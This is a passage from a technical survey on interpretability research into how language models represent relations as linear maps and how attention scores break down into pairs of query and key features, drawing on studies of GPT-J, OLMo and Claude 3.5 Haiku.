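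A more direct test, which no one appears to have tried, would treat each feature at each token position as a player and compare active, passive and role-swapped sentences. Sixteen features at each of five tokens would give 80 players and 3,160 pairs, which is well within the range of SPEX.

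## Relations as linear maps between entity representations

Second-order attribution assigns a score to each pair of features. A much coarser approach is to look for a single matrix that describes a whole relation. For example, if one matrix turns the vector for Paris into the vector for France and the vector for Kyoto into the vector for Japan, it describes the relation between a city and its country without reference to any features. Researchers first trained small systems to represent relations as matrices, and later looked for such matrices in language models trained only to predict text.

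### Relations as matrices

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represents each entity as a vector and each relation as a matrix. If a relation with matrix R links an entity with vector a to one with vector b, training adjusts the vectors and the matrix so that Ra is close to b. Ra must also be closer to b than to the other entities' vectors, because otherwise training could make every distance zero by shrinking all the vectors to zero.

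Their simplest example is arithmetic modulo 10. If the numbers 0 to 9 are spaced equally around a circle, so that 4 is at 144 degrees, adding 3 is a rotation by 108 degrees. This takes 4 to 252 degrees, the position of 7. The method found an equivalent arrangement from 70 of the 90 possible facts, and this arrangement gave the correct answer for all 90.

Linear Relational Embedding learned two small family trees with 12 relations, using vectors of only three dimensions. When Paccanaro and Hinton left both facts about Colin's aunts out of the training data, the trained system still named both aunts. On a real family tree with 49 people, most errors on new facts had the same form. The matrix for "brother of" behaved like "son of the parents of", so the system could name a man as his own brother. Paccanaro and Hinton attribute these errors to the lack of an explicit mechanism for variable binding.

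### Estimating a map from a language model's derivatives

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for similar maps in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, and in two other models. They did not train a matrix. For a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", which GPT-J continues with "trumpet", the procedure is:

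1. Take the subject's vector s, which is the residual stream at the last token of "Miles Davis" after an early or middle layer.
2. Take the vector o in the last layer at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next word.
3. Treat everything the model does in between as a function, o = F(s), and compute its Jacobian J at s.
4. Do this for eight subjects, each time listing the other seven in the prompt as examples. Average the Jacobians to get W, and average F(s) − Js to get a constant vector b.
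5. For a new subject, calculate βWs + b and use the model's own output layer to turn the result into a word.

JSAEs use the Jacobian as a training target, but here it is only measured. W on its own underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another, probably because of layer normalisation, so Hernandez and colleagues multiply it by a scale factor β. They chose one value of β for each model, 2.25 for GPT-J.

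They collected 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts and tested only those that the model already knew. Their first measure, faithfulness, is how often the map gives the same top word as the full model. The second, causality, tests an edit. To turn Miles Davis into a guitarist, they take o′ from a prompt about Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, and add

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

to the subject's vector. The edit succeeds if GPT-J now answers "guitar". W† is a low-rank approximate inverse of W, since a full inverse would greatly amplify noise in directions that W almost ignores.

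Faithfulness exceeded 60% for 48% of the relations. It averaged 59%, compared with 43% without the scale factor. Causality averaged 81%. The averages hide large differences between relations:

| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Person to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
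| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Person to occupation | 31 | 49% | 66% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies when prompted, so missing information does not explain the failures. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

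*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, where the method scored 87.5% on capitals and 7.5% on fathers. The paper also reports a flaw in the scoring, which considers only the first token of each answer. When asked where people studied, OLMo began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can score well without identifying any university.

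The causality figures also warrant some caution, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the rank of W† for each relation to maximize causality. The test also requires only that the edited answer change, so an edit would pass even if it replaced all of the model's information about Miles Davis with facts about Cat Stevens.

### What a low score means

The Jacobian method may score low even when a relation is linear, because the average derivative at eight subjects can be a poor estimate of the best linear map.

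Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained the map instead. From the vector for a sentence without any question, they trained a linear classifier to match the probabilities the model assigns when asked about the sentence's tense, truth, language or subjectivity. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the classifier reproduced the models' answers about tense and truth with F1 scores of about 0.90 or higher. The Jacobian method came close to the classifier's performance only for truth. It also took about 30 minutes for a single layer, while the classifiers took about 40 minutes for all layers combined.

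These properties each describe a single sentence and have between two and twenty possible answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about relations whose answers are names, such as those of fathers or chief executives. It shows that the 2023 scores can be too low. A trained classifier has the opposite weakness, since it may find information the model never uses.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, also trained linear maps, this time on facts about entities. Their maps go from the subject's vector to the output layer's vector for the first token of the answer. On Wikipedia facts that three models could recall, the map's top prediction was right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The maps worked best about three quarters of the way through the network and worse at earlier layers,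 which suggests that the model gradually adds facts about a subject to the subject's vector.

### Compressing many maps into one

A matrix for GPT-J has about 16.8 million entries, so 47 relations need about 788 million. Paccanaro and Hinton had already suggested that a system with many relations could build its matrices from a smaller set of basis matrices. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tried something very similar. In the simpler of their two designs, the matrix for relation r is

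W_r = c₁(r)B₁ + c₂(r)B₂ + …

where all relations share the matrices B, and the weights c depend linearly on a vector for the relation. Each B is itself the product of two thin matrices, also shared, with a small table of numbers between them. This arrangement is a simple tensor network, meaning several small tables of numbers that multiply together to give one large table. With 50 dimensions for subjects, 50 for objects and 30 for relations, it needs about 610,000 numbers.

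Networks with fewer than a million parameters gave the right answer more often than separate Jacobian maps, which matched the true answer 41% of the time on average. However, Christ and colleagues trained the networks on the correct answers rather than compressing the Jacobian maps, and this comparison seems to include the facts used in training, whereas each Jacobian map used eight examples. On new facts from an extended set of 79 relations, the networks averaged 42%, compared with 30% for guessing the most common answer. The maps therefore share a lot of structure, but the small networks are only moderately good at extending it to new facts.

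Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. A map that encoded only its own relation should fail on the others. Many did, but some pairs scored above 70%. Maps for relations involving countries, such as the country of a landmark and the main language of a country's people, could often replace one another. The maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were also interchangeable. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "its country" or "its gender", rather than encode specific relations.

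The evidence is uneven. The gender maps scored about 65% on one another's subjects, but there are only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would score at least 50%. Some of the overlap is also unrelated to meaning. The map from a word to its first letter also works on superlatives, probably because "sweet" and "sweetest" begin with the same token. The evidence is stronger for the groups built around countries, because they have many possible answers.

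### Relation or stored attribute?

The results raise doubt about whether the method captures the relation itself. A map that takes Paris to France may represent the relation between cities and countries, or it may only extract "France" from the Paris vector after earlier layers have added it there.

Two of Hernandez and colleagues' results point to the second explanation. Maps applied to a subject's initial embedding, before any layer had processed it, did much worse than maps applied to a later layer. Maps also worked about as well when the prompt contained only the subject's name, so the vector could contain the answer without words about the relation in the prompt.

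Rohweder and colleagues tested the idea more directly by leaving the relation out. They averaged Jacobians for the prompt "… is known for" over entities of the same type as the subject, multiplied the subject's vector by this average and ranked all words by the result. For "Russia", one version of this "entity lens" gives words such as "vodka" and "Kremlin". They checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer for each of 28 relations. The rank correlation between this score and the faithfulness of the relation's own map was 0.74. Relations thus tend to look linear when their answers are among the words associated with the subject regardless of the relation.

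The correlation is weaker in the six other models tested, at 0.43 to 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, a simpler method that decodes the subject's vector directly was a better predictor. The lens also predicts the extremes poorly. It underestimates how well maps with very few possible answers do, such as the gender of a name, and overestimates maps for parents.

### What the constant does

In a second experiment, Rohweder and colleagues combined the constant b from one relation's map with the subject term βWs from the map of another relation that has the same subjects. They tested capital and largest city on 22 countries where the two differ, and sport and playing position on 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers were correct.

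| Constant from | Facts | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Entity lens as subject term | No subject term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The constant for capitals works as well with the matrix for largest cities as with the matrix for capitals. In these cases, the constant determines which relation the answer belongs to, and the matrix mostly supplies information about the subject.

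It may seem odd that a constant can select the right fact. Suppose that the subject term for Australia raises the scores of both its capital and its largest city, while the constant for "capital" raises the scores of all capitals:

| Word | Score from "Australia" | Score from "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Canberra wins because it is the only word with points from both. The two contributions simply add, so the subject and the relation do not interact. More generally, take two subjects s and s′ and two relations q and r. With the same scale for both relations, the mixed difference between their predicted outputs is

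β(W_r − W_q)(s − s′)

The constants cancel, leaving only the difference between the matrices. If two relations had the same matrix, the mixed difference would be zero. Exchanging the terms is a rough test for interaction, and the experiment shows little interaction between these relations. However, the relations in each pair are closely related. Playing position nearly determines the sport, and capitals and largest cities are both cities. Exchanging the terms for a country's capital and its currency would be more informative.

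### Evidence that the matrix matters

The matrix does encode relations between word forms. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) dropped the constant and used Ws alone. In GPT-J, Ws matched the model's prediction 90% of the time for 14 word-form relations, such as singular to plural, compared with 95% for the full map. A word has several related forms, so a matrix that produces the right one without a constant must help select it. For other relations, removing the constant lowered the match rate from 61% to 40%.

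The full map also outperformed the matrix alone in other languages, scoring 68% against 56% on plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. On the typical colours of things, the full map scored 70% and the matrix alone 19%. Xia and Kalita did not test edits. Their prompts contained eight examples of the relation, so the subject's vector could already have contained some information about which form came next.

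Christ and colleagues trained a tensor network on arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9". The linear maps it produced for operations left out of training were right 96% of the time. A number's vector is unlikely to store the result of every possible operation as a separate attribute, so these maps seem to do some calculation. But the researchers trained the network on correct arithmetic, so the result shows that a linear map can calculate from GPT-J's number vectors. It doesn't show whether GPT-J does arithmetic this way. On non-arithmetic relations, the networks generalized only to new relations that were nearly interchangeable with ones from training.

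*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) measured how often models made up an answer about invented entities when they could have declined. It found that the rate was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 across four models and 15 relations. One possible reason is that a linear map gives an output for any vector, whether or not the model has stored a fact about the subject. The paper calls this explanation suggestive and does not test it with interventions.

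### A model of how attributes could be stored

Ravfogel and colleagues offer an account in which the two explanations partly meet. In their theory, a subject's vector is a sum with one term per relation:

s = A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + …

where v₁ is the vector of the subject's attribute for the first relation, such as birthplace, and A₁ places it in a separate part of the space. This has the same form as additive matrix binding, with relations as the roles. A linear map for a relation then finds the attribute in the right place. It does represent the relation, but only as an address within the subject's vector, and it contains no knowledge of which person was born where.

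They proved that such a scheme can store facts about N subjects and R relations in a number of dimensions proportional to R log N. They then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to test whether ordinary training produces it. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough, compared with 512 when they fixed the subject vectors at random values. Linear maps recovered the attributes almost perfectly from the trained vectors but not at all from the fixed ones.

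In their most persuasive test, they invented new random facts, calculated the subject vectors that would encode them under the same linear maps, and put those vectors into the network, leaving the rest of it unchanged. The network answered many questions about the new facts without further training. It had therefore learned how to select an attribute, while the subject vectors contained the facts themselves.

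For facts about named entities in language models, the evidence favours the view that the linear map reads an attribute already stored in the subject's representation. The map selects which attribute to retrieve, sometimes mainly through its constant term, but earlier layers have already connected Paris to France. Relations between word forms are a partial exception.

### Reversing a relation

A map from cities to countries has no true inverse, because Paris and Lyon both map to France. Christ and colleagues describe a method by Chanin and colleagues that applies an approximate inverse to "France". The resulting vector works as a classifier for French cities but doesn't identify any one city. Hernandez and colleagues' edits also use an approximate inverse, but only to move one subject's vector toward another's. These edits do not show that an inverse of the country-to-capital map can recover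 a country from its capital.

Language models often fail at this. A model that has learned "A is the parent of B" may not be able to infer "B is the child of A", a failure known as the reversal curse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, studied it by training transformers with about 206 million parameters on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out the facts about who the fathers and mothers were, so a model had to infer them from facts about sons, daughters and spouses. Some models got nearly all of the missing facts right and others mostly failed, depending on the random starting weights and on how strongly training penalised large weights.

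They then compared linear maps with a bilinear score, sᵀM_r o, which should be 1 if the relation holds between s and o and 0 otherwise. In a model that could reverse facts, the bilinear score picked the right person more than 95% of the time in the middle layers. The accuracy of the Jacobian maps stayed near or below one in three, the rate expected from guessing within the family. In a model that could not reverse facts, both methods did poorly.

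The comparison favours the bilinear score, since Kim and colleagues trained its matrices to separate true pairs from false ones and took the linear maps straight from the model's derivatives. Their reversal test is also weaker than it looks. They found that the transpose of the matrix for "husband" identifies wives. But

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs

for any matrix, so once M scores couples correctly in one direction, Mᵀ gives exactly the same scores in the other. Their test of combined relations is more informative, because nothing in the algebra guarantees it. Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave a matrix that identified fathers.

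The bilinear structure also predicted how models responded to edits. When Kim and colleagues edited a model to give a woman a different husband, models with a strong bilinear structure usually updated the new husband's wife and children as well, and the others did not. The accuracy of the bilinear score accounted for 94% of the variation between models in how well edits carried over to these related facts. Kim and colleagues suspect that attention heads are responsible for the structure, since attention scores have the same bilinear form. So far the evidence comes only from small models and invented families, and nobody has shown that a large language model stores its facts this way.

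### Stored facts and bindings made in context

A model can learn during training that Paris is in France and add this fact to the vector for Paris wherever the name appears, because the fact is true in every text. The event in "the dog bit the man" is specific to one text, and the method cannot recover it from the dog's vector because a token receives no information from later tokens.

A linear map from the vector at "man" to the dog could work, but only if the model had copied information about the dog into that vector, such as "bitten by a dog". If the vector instead stores an ordering ID, as in the experiments on binding and lookbacks, no fixed matrix can recover the dog from it, because "first" may refer to a dog in one text and a nurse in the next. None of the studies above fits a map to events of this kind.

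Hernandez and colleagues found that linear maps could in most cases recover a fact GPT-J had learned in training, even when the model's answer followed a false statement in the prompt. Their prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the answer. GPT-J almost always repeated the falsehood and gave the true answer in only 2% of 11,891 prompts. The maps for these relations, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. This figure was 63% when the prompt stated the falsehood once and added an instruction to repeat it.

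A role-swap test is also hard to apply to most of the relations on which the method succeeds. Paris is a city and France is a country, so their types alone reveal their roles. The test would be more informative for relations between two people, where either could be the parent, but these are among the relations on which the method performs worst. The map from a Pokémon to its evolved form, which also connects two entities of the same type, reached only 15% faithfulness.

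Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers come closest to passing such a test. All the relations draw on the same set of attributes, so knowing two of a subject's attributes does not show which relation each belongs to. Linear maps recovered the right attribute for each relation. When the researchers used the maps to change one attribute, the network's answer for that relation changed and its answers for the others mostly stayed the same. When they gave the network too few dimensions, 78% to 84% of its errors were attributes that belonged to the same subject under a different relation, roughly what one would expect if the roles had begun to overlap. In pretrained language models, they tested whether linear maps can recover the attributes but did not intervene on them.

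## Explaining attention scores by pairs of query and key features

A head's attention pattern shows which tokens the head attends to but not why. Unlike the output of a linear map, which depends on one token's vector, an attention score is computed from the vectors of two tokens. Because the score is a product of these vectors, an analyst with a feature dictionary can split it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token.

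### The expansion

Suppose that a head at the current token t computes its score for an earlier token s. The dictionary describes the two vectors as

x_t = Σᵢ aᵢ(t)vᵢ + c + e_t

x_s = Σⱼ aⱼ(s)vⱼ + c + e_s

where c is the dictionary's constant vector and e is the part of each vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Putting both into the score x_tᵀBx_s and multiplying out gives nine groups of terms.

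| | Key features | Key constant | Key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query features** | Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(t)aⱼ(s) vᵢᵀBvⱼ | Σᵢ aᵢ(t) vᵢᵀBc | Σᵢ aᵢ(t) vᵢᵀBe_s |
| **Query constant** | Σⱼ aⱼ(s) cᵀBvⱼ | cᵀBc | cᵀBe_s |
| **Query error** | Σⱼ aⱼ(s) e_tᵀBvⱼ | e_tᵀBc | e_tᵀBe_s |

The top left cell has one term for each pair of features. The coefficient vᵢᵀBvⱼ depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary, while the strengths aᵢ(t) and aⱼ(s) depend on the text.

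The cell below it contains key features that attract attention whatever the current token is. For example, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a head in GPT-2 Small that attends to square brackets from any token, mainly because of a constant bias.

The middle column has no effect on where the head attends. Its terms are the same for every earlier token, and adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

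For a small example, take a head that makes "Sally" attend to "Aunt" in "Aunt Sally", and suppose that only two features matter. The coefficients are:

| | Key: title | Key: first name |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: title** | 0 | −1 |
| **Query: first name** | 3 | 1 |

In this example, "Aunt" has strength 2 for the "title" feature and 1 for "first name", while "Sally" has strength 1 for "title" and 2 for "first name". The table compares the attention score in "Aunt Sally" with the score in "Sally Aunt".

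| Query feature, key feature | "Sally" attends to "Aunt" | "Aunt" attends to "Sally" |
|---|---|---|
| Title, title | 1 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Title, first name | 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1 | 2 × 2 × (−1) = −4 |
| First name, title | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 |
| First name, first name | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Score | 13 | 1 |

The score depends on which token attends to which, because a first name attending to a title has a different coefficient from a title attending to a first name. In a bilinear MLP layer, both factors contain the same vector, so only the average of the two coefficients, 3 and −1, would matter. If both coefficients were 1, their average, both scores above would be 7.

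The numbers are invented, but Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. They found heads that attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" mainly because of "first name" features on the query side and features for titles on the key side.

### From single scores to general rules

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applies the expansion to a 1.2-million-parameter transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. One of the model's heads attends to the opponent's moves. In the score between two consecutive moves, the largest terms paired evidence that the current move was black with evidence that the previous one was white. This evidence included the position embeddings, which indicate colour because the players normally alternate. Even this small model has about 1,000 active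 dictionary features at each token, so a single score has around a million terms.

Ge and colleagues applied the same expansion to an induction head in GPT-2 Small. Such a head continues a repeated phrase by finding the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. In "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM", the head attends from the second "Web" to the first "M". The pairs that contribute most to the attention score combine a "Web" feature at the current token with a feature for "the previous token is Web" at "M". An earlier head creates that key-side feature by copying information one token forward.

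Both studies explain particular scores in particular texts. A general description would need the whole table of coefficients, which is enormous. A dictionary of 24,576 features, the size that Ge and colleagues trained, gives about 604 million coefficients per head. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore trained a mask to find the coefficients that matter:

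1. They trained one dictionary for queries and one for keys, each with 2,400 features. The main training goal was to reproduce the attention pattern after softmax, so the dictionaries could ignore differences between scores too low to matter.
2. They calculated a coefficient for every query feature, key feature and head in a layer, about 69 million in total.
3. They multiplied each coefficient by a mask value and trained the mask to keep the pattern accurate with as few nonzero entries as possible.

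In the three layers tested, between 25,000 and 51,000 coefficients remained, less than 0.1% of the total. GPT-2 Small predicted text almost as well with the reconstructed patterns as with its own. But removing a layer's attention pattern altogether does relatively little damage to the model's predictions, which makes this result less impressive.

Some of the remaining pairs were easy to understand, such as one that makes months attend to numbers that could be days, but many others were opaque. Between 80% and 95% of the features in the two dictionaries stopped activating during training, which may mean that attention uses few features or that the training was poor.

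The same query-key pair was the most active for attention to names in two heads with opposite effects, one that copies names and one that suppresses copying. The difference between the heads must therefore lie mainly in what each does with a name after attending to it, which the query-key pair does not describe.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reads the table directly from the weights, without a mask. It applies softmax across each row, as if every key feature were a separate token, and looks for query features that would give most of their attention to a few key features. This makes key features compete with each other, which is artificial because in a real text the competition is between tokens, each carrying many features. However, a few terms can dominate real scores too. When *Interactions between crosscoder features* plotted the coefficients for the features active at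 two positions in one text, one pair was much stronger than the rest.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, also take into account what the head outputs. They trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and described its features with three kinds of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules:** a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". The city attracts attention from "speaks", and what the head copies from it promotes the output.
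- **Absence rules:** "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" suppresses "English". "Montreal" attracts attention, but what the head copies from it works against the output.
- **Counting rules:** the output depends on how often a word appears, or on whether it appears more often than another.

For most features, about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to predict fairly well whether the feature was active. Features in later layers needed more rules and were harder to predict. The test was rather easy because it compared the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly with 100 texts that didn't activate it.

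The absence rules are more surprising. One feature responds to "://" followed by "com", as in a web address, but "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and weakens the response. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the feature most would probably miss this. Friedman and colleagues tested such distractors in the first layer by adding up to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, and each copy lowered the feature's average activation further. The paper is less clear about how common distractors are, giving figures that range from over a quarter of features to a majority.

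### "Aunt Mary Sue": two matches that add up

Kamath and colleagues used the expansion to explain the attention behind attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. For each connection of interest, they identified the heads responsible and ranked the terms in those heads' attention scores by size.

One prompt mentions visits to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with a second "Aunt Mary", which Haiku continues with "Sue". At the last "Mary", the relevant heads attend to the earlier "Sue" for two reasons. A "Mary" feature at the current token matches a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle is active at both tokens and matches itself. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little to the attention score.

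If the "Mary" match contributes 3 to the score and the aunt match contributes 2, together they add 5. The attention weight is proportional to the exponential of the score.

| Earlier token | Score | Weight relative to a token with neither match |
|---|---|---|
| "Sue" in "Aunt Mary Sue" | 3 + 2 = 5 | 148 |
| A word after some other "Mary" | 3 | 20 |
| The name of another aunt | 2 | 7 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

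The contributions add in the attention score, so their effects on the attention weight multiply. A token with either match gets some attention, and a token with both gets far more. If the cross terms were large too, the head might be comparing one combined property of the two tokens. Without large cross terms, no single pair of query and key directions can account for the scores.

Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification. Several other pairs also contribute. For example, the constant on the query side interacts with general name features on the key side, which gives these heads a slight preference for names in any context.

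They do not report an intervention that removes one match and keeps the other, but they tested the aunt features on a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally". When they removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the key side of the scores at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The edit covered roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they kept the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the edits.

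### Concordance and discordance heads

In a second case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

In both versions, the decisive information reaches the colour word from the features at "banana". Those features differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the different answers. What differs clearly is which heads carry the information. Concordance heads carry it when the colour is right, and discordance heads carry it when the colour is wrong. Their scores depend on pairs of colour features on the query side and banana features on the key side:

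| Head | Yellow and banana | Red and banana |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Discordance | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

A concordance head that attends to "banana" activates a "plausible properties of things" feature at the colour word. A discordance head activates a "discordant statements" feature there instead. Later layers use these features to produce "Yes" or "No".

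In the prompt with "yellow", Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature, changing only the query side of these heads' scores. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate intervention strengths. The attention and the answer both changed as expected from the table, which is strong evidence that these pairs control the answer to this question.

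Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that an answer may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When the model is asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, a query-side feature at "23" for numbers separated by 5 interacts with the "5" on the key side. This raises the concordance heads' attention scores and lowers those of the discordance heads. Replacing "5" with "6" reverses both effects. As in the banana example, there is no clear sign that the model first computes the correct answer. It is unknown how many other properties the heads can check.

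In another of Kamath and colleagues' cases, Haiku gives the French for "big" as the opposite of "petit" (small), and query-side features for "opposite" help direct the attention. Weakening these features made the model predict synonyms of "small". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studied a similar prompt about the opposite of "large", in a model trained further to make its attention sparse. Five attention connections in late layers carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small". The paper describes this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues, but its "opposite" features act mainly on the key side, and features for bracketed tokens act on the query side. The agreement is only partial, because the side on which a feature acts is part of the explanation.

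### What heads do across ordinary text

An explanation based on one prompt may cover only a small part of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for examining heads across a broad sample of text and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In some cases the pairs show that heads with different attention patterns work in a similar way. One head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. This head also follows the induction pattern, but it matches a sound instead of a word.

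In other cases, the pairs give an incomplete rule. Haiku's tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part to the first. As expected, the pairs combine a feature for the three digits with a feature for "1", which suggests that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that the pairs did not show.

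The same head also connects the parts of long words and attends from one line break to the previous one. A head that helps select answers to multiple-choice questions seems to do fewer unrelated things. It uses separate sets of features for quizzes, sentiment classification and dialogue, but the key features always mark relevant content and the query features mark that the model is about to produce such content. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, though they don't have a description precise enough to test.

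Feature pairs can also explain attention that looks random. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The strongest pair was a query feature for Ivory Coast and a key feature for Zambia. An earlier head had copied the Zambia feature to the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used other African countries instead, the weight mostly stayed well above 0.08, with a median of 0.27.

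This fits a broader pattern in which the head attends to places that don't belong together. In a set of 185 sentences, each listed five cities as being in one country, although one city was foreign. The country's name attended most to the foreign city in 98% of them. But many of the head's examples in ordinary text do not clearly fit the pattern.

### Replacing attention heads with sparse ones

Even a complete list of feature pairs for each head may be hard to interpret if one head does several unrelated things or several heads share one task (attention superposition). *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which is to attention layers roughly what transcoders are to MLPs.

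Lorsa replaces the attention heads of one layer with thousands of smaller ones and trains them to reproduce the layer's output. Each small head writes in only one direction, and only the most active heads contribute at any token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the original 32 in each layer, with 128 active per token. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

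One Lorsa head in a smaller model, Pythia-160M, handles induction only for the word "you". Its query features are for words that often precede "you", such as "thank". Its key features are for "you" and for the same preceding words one token earlier. In Llama, He and colleagues found heads that each record a rough property of a number. For "36 + 62 =", one head places the first number between 27 and 43, another places its last digit between 4 and 6, and a third places that digit between 6 and 8, which together leave only 36.

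Lorsa simplifies a head's output much more than its scores. Performance dropped when He and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions in the QK circuit, so they kept the original number and let groups of heads share one circuit. Explaining a Lorsa head's score therefore still requires the full expansion into pairs of query and key features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa with this expansion for Qwen3-1.7B. Its attribution graphs contain Lorsa heads and list the main feature pairs that contribute to each head's attention.

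Researchers disagree about how well established attention superposition is. He and colleagues report that about a quarter of their learned heads correspond to several original heads. Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. For them, an example is a behaviour that becomes clear only when one looks at several heads together. The "you" head would not qualify, because the two original heads it draws on about equally both already perform induction on their own.

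Anthropic researchers also tried a sparse replacement layer. In a Transformer Circuits Thread update, they report finding some heads for specific word patterns and some that appeared to perform induction. The results were somewhat messy, most likely because the training was poorly optimised.

### What the expansion leaves out

The terms add up to the score, but an analyst can inspect only a few of them, and thousands of small terms with the same sign can together outweigh the largest one. To account for the small terms, the analyst can add up all the terms that contain a given feature. This sum shows how much the feature contributes to the score, but not which features it interacts with.

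A score also means little by itself, because softmax compares it with the scores of all the other tokens. A head could attend to A when A is present and otherwise to B, simply by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues point out that they would miss such a rule, since they study one pair of tokens at a time. The ratio of two tokens' attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so an analyst could expand

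x_tᵀB(x_s − x_s′)

to explain why the head prefers token s to token s′. With hundreds of tokens, however, it may not be obvious which comparison to make.

Another complication is that many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. B then changes with the distance between the tokens, so a pair of features no longer has a single coefficient. Kamath and colleagues expect the method to extend to such models. They also leave open how "Sally" attends to the most recent title when the text contains several.

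Analysts also treat the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, which is harmless when describing one score. But removing a feature changes the divisor, which rescales every other term, so the effect can differ from what the pair terms predict.

Five of the nine groups in the expansion involve reconstruction error. Ge and colleagues' SAEs for attention outputs explained between 69% and 92% of the variance, depending on the layer. These figures don't measure how much of a score is missing, because a head compares tokens along relatively few directions, where the error could be larger or smaller than average.

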